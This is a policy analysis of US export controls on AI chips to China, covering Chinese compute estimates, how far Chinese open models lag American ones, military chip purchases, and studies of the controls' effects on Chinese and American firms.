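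| Source of chips | H100 equivalents | 90 percent range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Sold by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14 percent of the 20 million H100 equivalents that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. Without the rented chips, it falls to 1.8 million, or 9 percent, which is close to Epoch AI's figure. The two estimates differ mainly in whether they include chips that Chinese companies use in other countries, such as Malaysia.

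A second ChinaTalk article, by Nick Corvino, works backwards from the computing needed to train and serve China's models and also arrives at about 2.8 million. The authors compared their results only after finishing, but Corvino had to assume how much of China's stock is working at any moment, and the agreement depends on his choice of 20 percent from a plausible range of 10 to 30. At 10 percent his estimate would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent 1.9 million.

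China had 1,590,000 petaflops of AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to an official Chinese figure cited by a ChinaTalk reader. If the figure counts 16-bit calculations, as official Chinese figures usually do, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, a little below ChinaTalk's total for chips inside China.

### Converting 80,000 chips into one unit

Suppose a Chinese cloud company owns 80,000 AI chips of four kinds. The computing power factors below come from ChinaTalk's chip counts. Each memory bandwidth factor is the chip's bandwidth divided by the H100's 3,350 gigabytes per second.

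| Chip | Number | H100s per chip, by computing power | Total | H100s per chip, by memory bandwidth | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H800 | 10,000 | 1.00 | 10,000 | 1.00 | 10,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 40,000 | 0.15 | 6,000 | 1.19 | 47,600 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 20,000 | 0.77 | 15,400 | 0.96 | 19,200 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 10,000 | 0.34 | 3,400 | 0.48 | 4,800 |
| All | 80,000 | | 34,800 | | 81,600 |

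The company has the computing power of about 35,000 H100s but the memory bandwidth of about 82,000. Computing power is the better guide to its capacity for training, while memory bandwidth is the better guide to its capacity for answering individual users, at least as an upper limit. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which have high memory bandwidth relative to their computing power, so national totals in H100 equivalents understate how many users it can serve.

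They may also overstate its ability to train models. The conversion uses advertised speeds, and Chinese developers have struggled to use Ascend chips as efficiently as Nvidia's.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, so analysts usually measure China's lag by comparing open models with closed American ones.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimated that the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was about three months behind the best public closed models. On 3 December, Kimi scored 337 points on an index that combines many tests, while the top public closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Raschka based the estimate on an earlier Claude model, which had reached Kimi's level 93 days before.

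The same model was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) dates its first launch to 24 October, when it was 53 days behind. The lag grows daily until the next Chinese release and then drops, so a single reading depends heavily on its date.

Others have measured different things. Epoch AI averaged the lag on its own general index from January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and the UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) give figures for cybersecurity alone. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests, some private. EconoTimes reported that a group of US senators cited other people's estimates in a letter of 12 November.

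| Source | What it covers | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open model, general ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average for 2026 | Best open models, general ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Best open models, cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Best open model, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Senators, November 2026 | China's most advanced AI | 6–9 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public tests | 4–6 months |
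| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private tests | 8–10 months |

The last two rows probably explain much of the disagreement. Developers can train their models on public test questions or similar ones, and Chinese companies that want attention for a new release have good reason to do so. Private tests are harder to prepare for. The true lag in everyday usefulness is probably nearer the middle of the table than the top.

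The lag also depends on the subject. Barry's figure is for GLM-5.3, which was the best open model for cybersecurity before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. AISI later found that Kimi performed about as well on three simulated computer networks as Claude Mythos 5, a model from June 2026, which puts the lag at about five months. Neither model completed the hardest network.

All measures based on public models leave out models that companies haven't released. Raschka notes that American labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Chinese labs may have unreleased models too, but they have less computing power to spare for models that earn nothing.

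### Why isn't the lag longer?

Chinese AI is less far behind than the gap in total computing power alone would suggest. Based on Epoch AI's figures for each country's share, the United States has about seven times as much computing power as China. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio at nine to one. Bogaart and colleagues report that new computing capacity worldwide is doubling every nine months. At that rate, a sevenfold gap is 2.8 doublings, or about 25 months, while most of the measured lags are between three and nine months.

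Even that comparison may overstate China's position, because fewer leading developers share the American total. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had somewhat under 4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. That would average about 1.3 million each, nearly half of ChinaTalk's total for all Chinese users.

The controls' effect on Chinese AI depends partly on the chips developers had before the rules took effect. High-Flyer, the investment firm that owns DeepSeek, already had 1,000 GPUs in 2019, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. When it later bought more, only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, had as many chips. Chinese companies also bought about 116,000 H800s before BIS restricted them in October 2023, and Moonshot used H800s for Kimi K2, which it released almost two years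 later. A rule can therefore take several years to affect models, and the effect of the 2023 rule may still be growing.

Renting also hides the effect of the controls, since it accounts for more than a third of ChinaTalk's total. ChinaTalk seems wrong to doubt that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs from so far away. During training the chips exchange data with each other inside the data centre, and it doesn't matter if progress reports take an extra tenth of a second to reach Beijing. Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are a more likely obstacle.

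Efficient methods let Chinese companies do more with the chips they have. DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses about 3 percent of its weights for each token, which saves most of the arithmetic. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's improvement to similar changes, including a way for the model to refer back to earlier text with less computation. But Chinese companies publish many of their methods, and once American engineers have read about one that triples what 10,000 chips can do, they can use it to triple what 70,000 can do. Efficiency helps China most when it makes extra computing power less useful, and there is little sign of that while American companies keep buying chips so fast.

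### Learning from American models

Chinese developers can also train on answers from American models, a practice called distillation. They send a closed model many thousands of questions and train their own model to imitate the replies. This saves them some of the expensive trial and error that went into the original.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fake accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with Claude. If the answers averaged 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.1 percent of the text on which DeepSeek trained V4-Pro. Distillation on that scale can't replace the main training run, but it could help a lot at the end of training, when developers use far less data to teach a model to reason and use tools.

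Moonshot denies that copying explains Kimi K3. 佘 argues that K3.1 Pro proves Moonshot right, because the company released it after American companies had tightened their defences. The timing is some evidence against the claim that Chinese progress comes only from copying, but Moonshot could have used answers it had collected earlier, or through fake accounts that the new defences missed. Chinese companies released no flagship models in the two months before K3.1 Pro, which fits either explanation.

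Distillation makes the lag a poor measure of the controls' effect. It lets developers do more with fewer chips, which hides a shortage. It also creates a lag of its own, because a Chinese company that relied on copying would still be a few months behind with unlimited chips, since it couldn't copy a model before its release.

### What Chinese developers say about shortages

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, quotes this remark in arguing for stricter controls.

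DeepSeek was more specific in its December 2025 report on V3.2, where it wrote that the model knew less about the world than leading closed models because it had been trained with less computing power. This is unusually direct evidence for the second step in the chain, from less computing power to weaker models, because it comes from engineers describing a particular weakness in their own product. Their explanation also fits how these models work, since a model picks up most of its general knowledge in the main training run, which requires a lot of computing power.

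In January 2026, Lin Junyang, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote large amounts to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at no more than 20 percent.

Unlike the developers who complained of chip shortages, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in May 2025 that the company had enough chips to train several more generations of models. Shareholders were worried about the H20 restrictions, so he had reason to sound calm. Developers who want Beijing to allow imports have reason to emphasize shortages. But their statements agree with the chip counts, and the DeepSeek report was written for other engineers, so it is less likely to have been an attempt to influence policy.

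The shortage may matter more for what companies do with a finished model. Parrack argues that the American advantage lies less in a research lead of a few months than in computing power, which can run more AI researchers, experiments and AI workers across the economy. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026) that Chinese policymakers aim to put AI to practical use and aren't pursuing human-level general AI. If so, a shortage of chips for serving users hurts their plans more than lagging on tests does.

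### What would the lag have been without controls?

The controls may have cut China's AI computing power by something like 40 to 60 percent, a rough estimate that assumes China would otherwise have kept its share of chip sales. In 2023 Nvidia told investors that China and other restricted destinations had provided 20 to 25 percent of its data-centre revenue. At that share, China would have more than a fifth of the world's AI computing power. It now has about 10 percent inside the country, or 14 percent counting rented chips.

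This estimate could be too high, because American companies have increased their spending so quickly that China's share would probably have fallen anyway. Beijing has also turned away chips that Washington was willing to sell. On the other hand, Chinese developers with plenty of chips might have earned more and ordered more.

Halving a country's computing power sets it back about nine months at the present rate of growth. At that rate, the sevenfold gap in computing power should put China 25 months behind, but the actual lag is only three to nine months. If the effect of a halving shrinks in the same proportion, the controls account for about one to three months of the lag. This estimate depends on efficiency, copying and open research continuing to offset most of the gap. The controls would have a larger effect if American companies stopped the copying, or if AI systems took over much of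 the research and computing power determined its pace.

The lag has also shrunk while the controls have tightened. AISI put it at 6 to 10 months in cybersecurity through most of 2025, and at 4 to 7 months in July 2026. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Opponents can reasonably cite this as evidence that the controls have failed to widen the gap, but it doesn't show that the gap would be the same without them.

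Ergo, an American open model that Amazon released in December 2026, was about six months behind the best closed model, twice as far behind as Kimi, even though Amazon can buy any chip it likes. Amazon may have been aiming for a cheap model instead of the best one, but the example shows that a developer can be six months behind for reasons unrelated to export controls.

Several groups have tried to estimate what a change of policy would do:

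- IFP compared Nvidia's Blackwell chips with the older Hopper generation, which includes the H200. It concluded that Chinese labs with access to Hoppers could build training clusters as capable as American ones for about 50 percent more money, a premium the Chinese government could partly cover.
- The forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *Why America Wins*, expected China to be only three to six months behind with a fifth of America's computing power, provided that it pooled most of its chips in one national project. DeepSeek had barely 1 percent of the world's total and Google about 15. In 2026 Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek were still building up separate stocks, so China had got to a similar lag without the pooling.
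- Anthropic has described two scenarios for 2028, one of them with China close to or ahead of the United States thanks to American chips. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from tighter controls.
- Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares a policy of trading chip access for concessions with one of strict enforcement, and considers something in between more likely.

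These are forecasts of what different policies might lead to, and they don't measure what the controls since 2022 have done.

### American chips in Chinese military purchases

The best-known study of military purchases is *Silicon Twist*, which Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown University's CSET published in June 2022. They examined 24 public contracts that Chinese military units and state-owned arms companies awarded in 2020. The contracts named 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel or Microsemi. The researchers found no orders for high-end Chinese AI chips. Most buyers went through Chinese middlemen, so the American designers might not have known where their chips ended up.

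The study showed that the Chinese military preferred American chips when it could get them. It predates the main controls and covers very few chips, and the most secret programmes don't publish their contracts.

Reuters, using more recent records, reported in January 2024 that Chinese military bodies, universities and state research institutes had kept buying small batches of Nvidia chips after the 2022 rule. The Harbin Institute of Technology, which was already under American export restrictions, bought six A100s in May 2023 to train an AI model. In October 2025 Reuters found that researchers at military-linked universities were still naming the A100 in patent applications, but it couldn't tell whether they had bought the chips before the ban. It also found growing military interest in Huawei's chips.

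A September 2025 CSET study suggests why the Entity List has trouble stopping such purchases. It covered 2,857 AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two, about three quarters were companies and institutes outside the traditional arms industry. A seller who checks the list may therefore not find a customer that works for the military.

Larger claims are harder to support. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) asserts that Chinese companies and the Chinese military hold $10 billion of restricted Nvidia chips, but that figure does not separate the military's share. The strongest recent allegation comes from the New York smuggling case, in which prosecutors say some servers went to customers with military ties.

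### Does an army need many chips?

Jensen Huang argued in July 2025 that the Chinese military already had plenty of computing power and wouldn't rely on American chips that Washington could cut off. The purchasing records contradict his claim about American chips. But his claim about existing computing power is a serious objection to the controls, because many military uses of AI need very little hardware.

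A drone that recognises targets carries one small chip. Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin, a module made for robots, performs about 138 trillion 8-bit operations per second, not counting the speedup from skipping zeros. That gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 1,100, below the lowest threshold for AI chips, which is 1,600. Training the drone's recognition program might take one server with eight GPUs. Export controls can't reliably keep individual servers out of a country that smugglers probably supply with 100,000 or more AI chips a year.

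The Chinese military can also use civilian models. In June 2025 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in purchasing records from the military and its suppliers. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek's V4-Pro takes up 1,600 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of twelve H200s. A military unit could therefore run one of China's most capable models on a closed network with two ordinary servers.

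Some military work needs a lot of computing power. Simulating nuclear weapons takes a supercomputer, which is why BIS acted against Tianhe-2 in 2015. Searching satellite images of the whole Pacific every day, or running thousands of AI agents that look for weaknesses in foreign networks, would take up a large data centre. A general staff that used language models as widely as a big company does would need far more than two servers.

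The controls can do little about guided weapons and small specialised systems. They have a better chance of limiting military AI that runs at scale, and of keeping the models it uses a few months behind American ones. But the military may be the last to feel a shortage, because the Chinese government can give it priority. If 50,000 H100 equivalents were enough for all the military's needs, that would be less than 2 percent of ChinaTalk's total, and commercial developers would bear nearly all of the shortage.

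## Have the controls weakened or strengthened China's chip industry?

The controls have probably increased Chinese chip companies' sales while keeping their best technology several years behind. Studies of individual companies consistently find that restricted firms lose American suppliers and turn to Chinese ones, but the findings differ on whether those firms then do more research.

Controls on chips and controls on chipmaking machines affect the industry in opposite ways, and many people confuse the two when they argue about whether "the controls" work. A Chinese cloud company that can't buy Nvidia's GPUs becomes a likely customer for Huawei, but Huawei has fewer and weaker chips to sell because Chinese foundries can't buy ASML's best machines.

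### The case that the controls keep China behind

David Feith, who handled technology policy on President Trump's National Security Council, makes the fullest recent case for the controls in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (Feith, 2026). His best example is extreme-ultraviolet lithography, because the United States has worked with the Netherlands since 2019 to keep those machines out of China, and Chinese foundries still can't make the most advanced chips at scale. He also cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate is higher, at a little under 4 percent of Nvidia's output, but it supports the same point.

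Feith rejects the idea that controls cause China to build its own chip industry. He points out that China came to lead or compete strongly in high-speed rail, solar panels, batteries and electric cars without comparable American restrictions. He argues that easing the controls would "subsidize" Chinese chipmakers' progress by giving them the tools and know-how they lack.

Those examples support his view of China's motive, since Beijing evidently doesn't need an American ban to want its own industry. They are less reassuring about the result, because they also show how far Chinese companies can get with a large home market and state support. But Chinese solar companies had an advantage that Chinese chip foundries lack, because they could buy the best foreign machines while they learned.

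Officials of both parties have defended the controls. Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, said in 2024 that "export controls are working" and that Chinese technology was years behind. At a December 2026 hearing on Nvidia, the Senate Banking Committee's Republican chairman and leading Democrat both called for keeping advanced chips from China (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Raimondo was defending her own department's rules, and Feith a policy he had worked on. American AI developers that support the controls would also benefit from weaker Chinese competitors.

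### The case that the controls backfire

In Taipei in May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls "a failure". He said they had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster, according to SpaceDaily's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* (2025).

Suppose a Chinese internet company expects to need 50,000 AI chips over the next three years. It would prefer Nvidia's, but Washington may ban the sales before it has bought them all. It therefore orders some from Huawei and pays engineers to adapt its software to them. Huawei earns money for its next design and learns from the customer's complaints. If Nvidia is barred from selling and later allowed to resume, the customer has less reason to go back.

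Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, writes in Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* that the controls have delayed Chinese projects and forced companies to use weaker chips, but he expects them to produce a stronger competitor in the long run. René Haas, the chief executive of Arm, has also said that the controls force other ecosystems "to grow up". CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls limit China's access in the short term but make its push for independence more urgent.

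Nvidia and Arm want to sell to China, and ITIF gets part of its funding from technology companies. Broadband Breakfast's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* reports that Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, said he didn't consider Huang an "objective, credible source" on chip sales. The Chinese government also wants Washington to believe that controls are futile, and its newspapers regularly say so. In Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), Chinese experts predict that American pressure will speed up the move to domestic chips.

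Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, has no such obvious stake. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, he argues that Washington is building the rival it fears, and that it can't limit computing power without extending the controls to more and more of the digital economy. The data-centre rule of November 2026 fits his second point well.

In his written statement to the Senate in December 2026, Huang did not repeat the argument that the controls backfired. He said only that America is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He was there to answer questions about smuggling, so he may have left the argument out to avoid a second dispute.

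### What American suppliers lost

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, is the best-known study of the cost to American companies. It identifies American suppliers whose Chinese customers BIS later put on the Entity List or one of two similar lists, and compares them with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry.

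This method is called difference-in-differences. If, for example, the affected suppliers' sales rise by 2 percent while the comparison companies' sales rise by 10 percent, researchers attribute the 8-point gap to the restriction. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, which researchers check by comparing the groups' growth before the restriction. In this study, the number of Chinese customers that the two groups lost or gained followed similar trends until the restrictions began.

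The suppliers' share prices fell by 2.5 percent more than expected in the 20 days after an announcement. The average company lost $857 million in market value, and all 156 together lost about $130 billion. Over the next three years, their revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 6.6 percent relative to the comparison group. Their investment in buildings and equipment didn't fall significantly, but banks charged them higher interest rates.

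The suppliers also lost business that the rules still allowed. They ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with Chinese customers that weren't on the lists, and started 60 to 68 percent fewer new ones. The researchers suggest that suppliers feared those customers would pass goods on to restricted companies or end up on a list themselves. The suppliers found no significant number of replacement customers in America or allied countries within three years.

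These results are good evidence that the Entity List hurts American suppliers, but they are weak evidence about the effects of the AI chip rules. The company accounts end in 2022, the year BIS introduced those rules, and the sample covers many industries. The $130 billion is a change in the companies' market value, not lost sales.

Nvidia has lost sales in China, but it can't plausibly be short of money for research. Its revenue from China was about $17 billion in the year to January 2025. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, its total revenue was $96.2 billion, 106 percent more than a year earlier. At that rate, it takes in $17 billion in less than three weeks. Its forecast for the next quarter assumed no sales of data-centre processors in China.

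Makers of chipmaking machines are more exposed. Applied Materials, the largest American one, earned 37 percent of its revenue in China in its 2024 financial year, and it has foreign competitors. *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study of monthly trade data done for the European Commission, found that exports of such machines from the European Union, Japan and Singapore rose significantly after the American measures. Some of Singapore's exports may come from American companies' factories there, so the increase may not all be a loss to American firms.

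A complete break with China would cost American chip companies much more. *Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025), a report for ITIF, estimates that they would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year. In its model, South Korean companies would gain $21 billion of that, European companies $15 billion, Taiwanese companies $14 billion, Japanese companies $12 billion and Chinese companies only $9 billion.

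If allies don't join a US ban on chip sales to China, their companies take most of the business and China still gets its chips. If they do join, China gets fewer chips, but Chinese chipmakers face less competition at home. A defender of the controls in CSIS's *Back & Forth 5* wants to block foreign sources as well as American ones, which would deny China more technology but also give its chipmakers more protection.

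### What happened to restricted Chinese companies

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) found much larger losses on the Chinese side. The three researchers work at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. They compared companies on the Entity List with other Chinese companies between 2012 and 2024, including many that aren't publicly traded. Being on the list cut revenue by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and assets by 36 percent, but had no significant effect on the companies' solvency.

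The revenue figure probably overstates the damage to Chinese industry as a whole. The researchers couldn't systematically see whether a restricted company moved business to a new, unlisted one. Huawei's sale of Honor would look like lost revenue in such a study, although Honor's phones stayed on the market. If an unlisted Chinese competitor takes over a restricted company's customers, the competitor's growth also widens the measured gap.

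Crosignani and colleagues found that restricted companies ended relationships with American suppliers but added Chinese ones, leaving them with about as many suppliers as before. Their existing suppliers outside the United States also earned more. Investors seem to expect this shift away from American suppliers. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a study from Peking University, reports that share prices of the restricted companies' Chinese suppliers rose 3.48 percent around the announcements, while those of their American suppliers fell 2.93 percent.

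The evidence on research is more mixed. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank paper, compared 182 restricted companies with similar ones among about 28,000 regular patent applicants. Restricted companies applied for fewer patents, and other inventors cited those patents less. The whole decline came from companies that had worked with American inventors. Companies with many patents suffered less, and companies that developed technologies used in the restricted fields slightly increased their patenting.

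*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite after an earlier American rule, which in 2007 restricted exports that might help the Chinese military. BIS had drafted a list of 77 product categories, then removed 18 after consulting industry. The study compared Chinese companies that had imported products in the 59 restricted categories with companies that had imported only products in the 18 removed ones.

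Imports of the restricted products from the United States fell by 89.5 percent, and total imports of them fell by 55.4 percent, so other foreign suppliers didn't fill the gap. The affected companies raised research spending by 49.1 percent and patent applications by 41.3 percent. Their Chinese suppliers more than quadrupled their patent applications related to the restricted products.

This is the strongest statistical support for the backfire argument. Both groups bought goods that BIS had considered restricting, so they are more alike than restricted companies and ordinary ones would be. The comparison is still imperfect because BIS decided what to restrict partly by whether China could get it elsewhere. The share of companies applying for any patent rose by only 2.8 percentage points, so the increase came mostly from a small minority. The 2007 rule also did not cut off a whole industry's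 access to its most advanced machines.

Several other studies of companies listed on Chinese stock exchanges reach different conclusions about how restrictions affected research and innovation. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* and *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* both find that restrictions increased research. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) finds no increase in research spending. *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation* (Yu, Wang and Zhang), which uses data from before Huawei was restricted, finds that innovation fell in the short term, partly because companies had to import lower-quality products.

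| Study | Companies | Years | Effect of the restriction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Albertson and colleagues | Chinese, publicly traded and private | 2012–2024 | Revenue −58%, employment −33% |
| Cao and colleagues | Chinese companies with regular patents | 2006–2021 | Fewer and less-cited patents |
| Liu and colleagues | Chinese importers | 2001–2013 | Research spending +49.1%, patents +41.3% |
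| *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* | Publicly traded manufacturers | Not stated | Research intensity +16.58% |
| *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* | Publicly traded | 2017–2022 | More patents and research spending |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Matched Chinese companies | 2015–2022 | No increase in research spending |
| Yu and colleagues | Publicly traded | 2010–2017 | Less innovation in the short term |

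### Why the studies disagree

BIS tends to restrict companies with advanced technology, military customers or close ties to the state, and such companies may have been about to increase their research anyway. Beijing may also give them extra money because Washington has restricted them. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* names government subsidies as one way the restrictions increased research. A subsidy may still produce useful technology, but the cost to the Chinese state doesn't appear in the company's results.

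A study limited to publicly traded companies is also likely to find more resilience than there is across the whole Entity List, because these companies can raise money from investors more easily than small private ones can. The Peking University researchers counted 670 Chinese organisations on the list, of which only 46 traded on mainland stock exchanges.

Research intensity can also mislead, because it is usually research spending divided by revenue and so rises when revenue falls. If a company's revenue dropped by 14 percent and its research spending stayed the same, its research intensity would rise by about 16 percent. Huawei's research intensity rose from 16 to 22 percent in 2021, although its research spending barely changed.

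Patent counts depend on where companies want to sell as well as on what they invent. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) suggests that some Chinese companies filed fewer patents abroad because their American market was shrinking. It also finds that American applications for Chinese patents in restricted fields fell by 12 to 40 percent compared with other fields.

The biggest gap in this research is that it can't easily measure the effects of rules that apply to everyone. When BIS restricted AI chips and advanced chipmaking machines for all of China in October 2022, no unrestricted Chinese foundries were left to compare with SMIC, so evidence about those controls has to come from the industry itself.

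### Sales and share listings

Cambricon, a Beijing company that designs AI chips, has been on the Entity List since December 2022. Its revenue fell by about 3 percent in 2023 and was down again in the first half of 2024, so a study that stopped there would have counted it as a victim. In the first half of 2025 it reported revenue of 2.88 billion yuan (about $400 million), more than 40 times as much as a year earlier, and a profit of about 1 billion yuan. That August, its shares became the most expensive on the Chinese market, ahead of the liquor maker Kweichow Moutai, according to Fortune (2025). (This compares the price of one share and not the value of the companies.)

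Investors have also put money into younger designers:

| Company | Stock exchange and date | Money raised | First-day rise in share price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moore Threads | Shanghai, December 2025 | 8 billion yuan ($1.1 billion) | 425% |
| MetaX | Shanghai, December 2025 | 4.2 billion yuan ($600 million) | About 700% |
| Biren | Hong Kong, January 2026 | HK$5.6 billion ($720 million) | 76% |

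Moore Threads had sales of 438 million yuan in 2024 and lost more than three times that amount. After its first day of trading, investors valued it at about 280 billion yuan, more than 600 times those sales. Moore Threads and Biren both raised money despite being on the Entity List.

Such share prices reflect investors' hopes, including the hope that Nvidia will stay out of the market. They make it cheaper for these companies to raise money for engineers and new designs. But Moore Threads can't use the money to order advanced chips from TSMC without an American licence, and at SMIC it has to compete with Huawei for wafers.

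Makers of chipmaking machines may be a better example of what controls can do for local suppliers. Sales at Naura, one of them, grew by about 35 percent a year from 2017 to 2019 and by more than 50 percent a year over the next three years, according to its annual reports. They reached almost 30 billion yuan ($4 billion) in 2024. Growth sped up after the US restricted Huawei and SMIC, which fits the argument that controls backfire, but China was also building many more chip factories in those years.

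### How much was policy already?

China was trying to replace imported chips long before the main controls. In June 2014 its State Council published guidelines calling for volume production of 14- or 16-nanometre chips by 2020 and an internationally advanced industry by 2030. SMIC met the first goal at the end of 2019, while it could still buy American machines freely. The Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, aimed to have domestic suppliers provide 70 percent of core components and materials by 2025.

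The Chinese government set up the first of three national investment funds in 2014. The funds buy shares in chip companies, usually alongside local governments and state banks.

| National fund | Started | Size | Size compared with China's GDP that year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | September 2014 | 139 billion yuan (about $21 billion) | 0.22% |
| Second | October 2019 | 204 billion yuan ($28.9 billion) | 0.21% |
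| Third | May 2024 | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) | 0.26% |

In yuan, each fund was much bigger than the last. As a share of GDP, the second was no bigger than the first, although the government started it five months after BIS restricted Huawei, and the third was about a fifth bigger than the second. If these funds are typical of state support for the industry, the controls led to some extra spending but didn't start it. They may not be typical, because the industry also gets local funds, cheap loans and tax breaks, which are harder to add up.

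The controls probably changed private companies' behaviour more than the government's. A Chinese foundry had little reason to try an unproven local machine while it could buy a better one from Applied Materials, whatever the State Council wanted. After 2019 it had to consider what would happen if American deliveries stopped. American Affairs, an American policy journal, describes Huawei as the centre of a network of about 2,000 companies across the chip supply chain, with about 30 organisations working on advanced lithography. So many companies would probably not have accepted the cost and risk of that work if foreign suppliers had still been dependable.

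### The order to state-funded data centres

Beijing has since added restrictions of its own. In November 2025 Reuters reported that the government had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Those less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). The government would decide case by case on projects that were further along.

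The report relied on two unnamed sources, and the government did not publish the order. If the report is accurate, the order covers a large part of the market. Reuters counted more than $100 billion of state funding for AI data centres since 2021.

The timing supports Feith's view of Beijing's motives. Washington had agreed that summer to license the H20 again, so the order shut out chips that Nvidia might have been able to sell. But Washington had stopped H20 sales without warning in April, which gave Chinese officials a practical reason to distrust American supplies. Both explanations are probably partly right. Beijing also needed an order only because some operators would otherwise have bought foreign chips, which suggests that Chinese chips couldn't yet win all of those sales on quality and price.

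China's purchasing rules and the American export controls together helped Chinese makers win close to half of the country's AI chip market by the first half of 2026. Because both governments' policies protect these makers from foreign competition, Nvidia would regain only as much of the market as Beijing allowed if Washington lifted its controls.

### Has the technical gap narrowed?

A company can double its sales at home without getting any closer to the best foreign technology. For advanced chips, the simplest measure of that gap is how many years SMIC, China's leading foundry, lags behind TSMC in reaching a similar manufacturing process.

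| Process | TSMC volume production | SMIC production | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28 nm | 2011 | 2015 | 4 years |
| 14–16 nm | 2015 | 2019 | 4 years |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2021 for a small bitcoin-mining chip, 2023 for phones | 3–5 years |
| Improved 7 nm | 2020 | 2025 | 5 years |
| 5 nm | 2020 | Not by late 2026 | At least 6 years |

Before the controls, SMIC was about four years behind TSMC. The gap stayed roughly the same through SMIC's first 7-nanometre chips, a better result than many supporters of the controls expected, but it has grown since. SMIC slowed at the point where TSMC began to rely on extreme-ultraviolet machines, so the denial of those machines is the most likely reason. Measuring the gap in years also leaves out SMIC's higher costs and lower yields.

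The backfire argument is mainly about the longer term, so the table can't refute it. If Chinese companies develop their own extreme-ultraviolet machines around 2030, they may have a complete supply chain that Washington can no longer interrupt. American toolmakers would then face a new competitor, having already lost a large customer. If the machines take until 2040, few people in Washington would consider the controls a failure, because they will have held back Chinese chipmaking for two decades.

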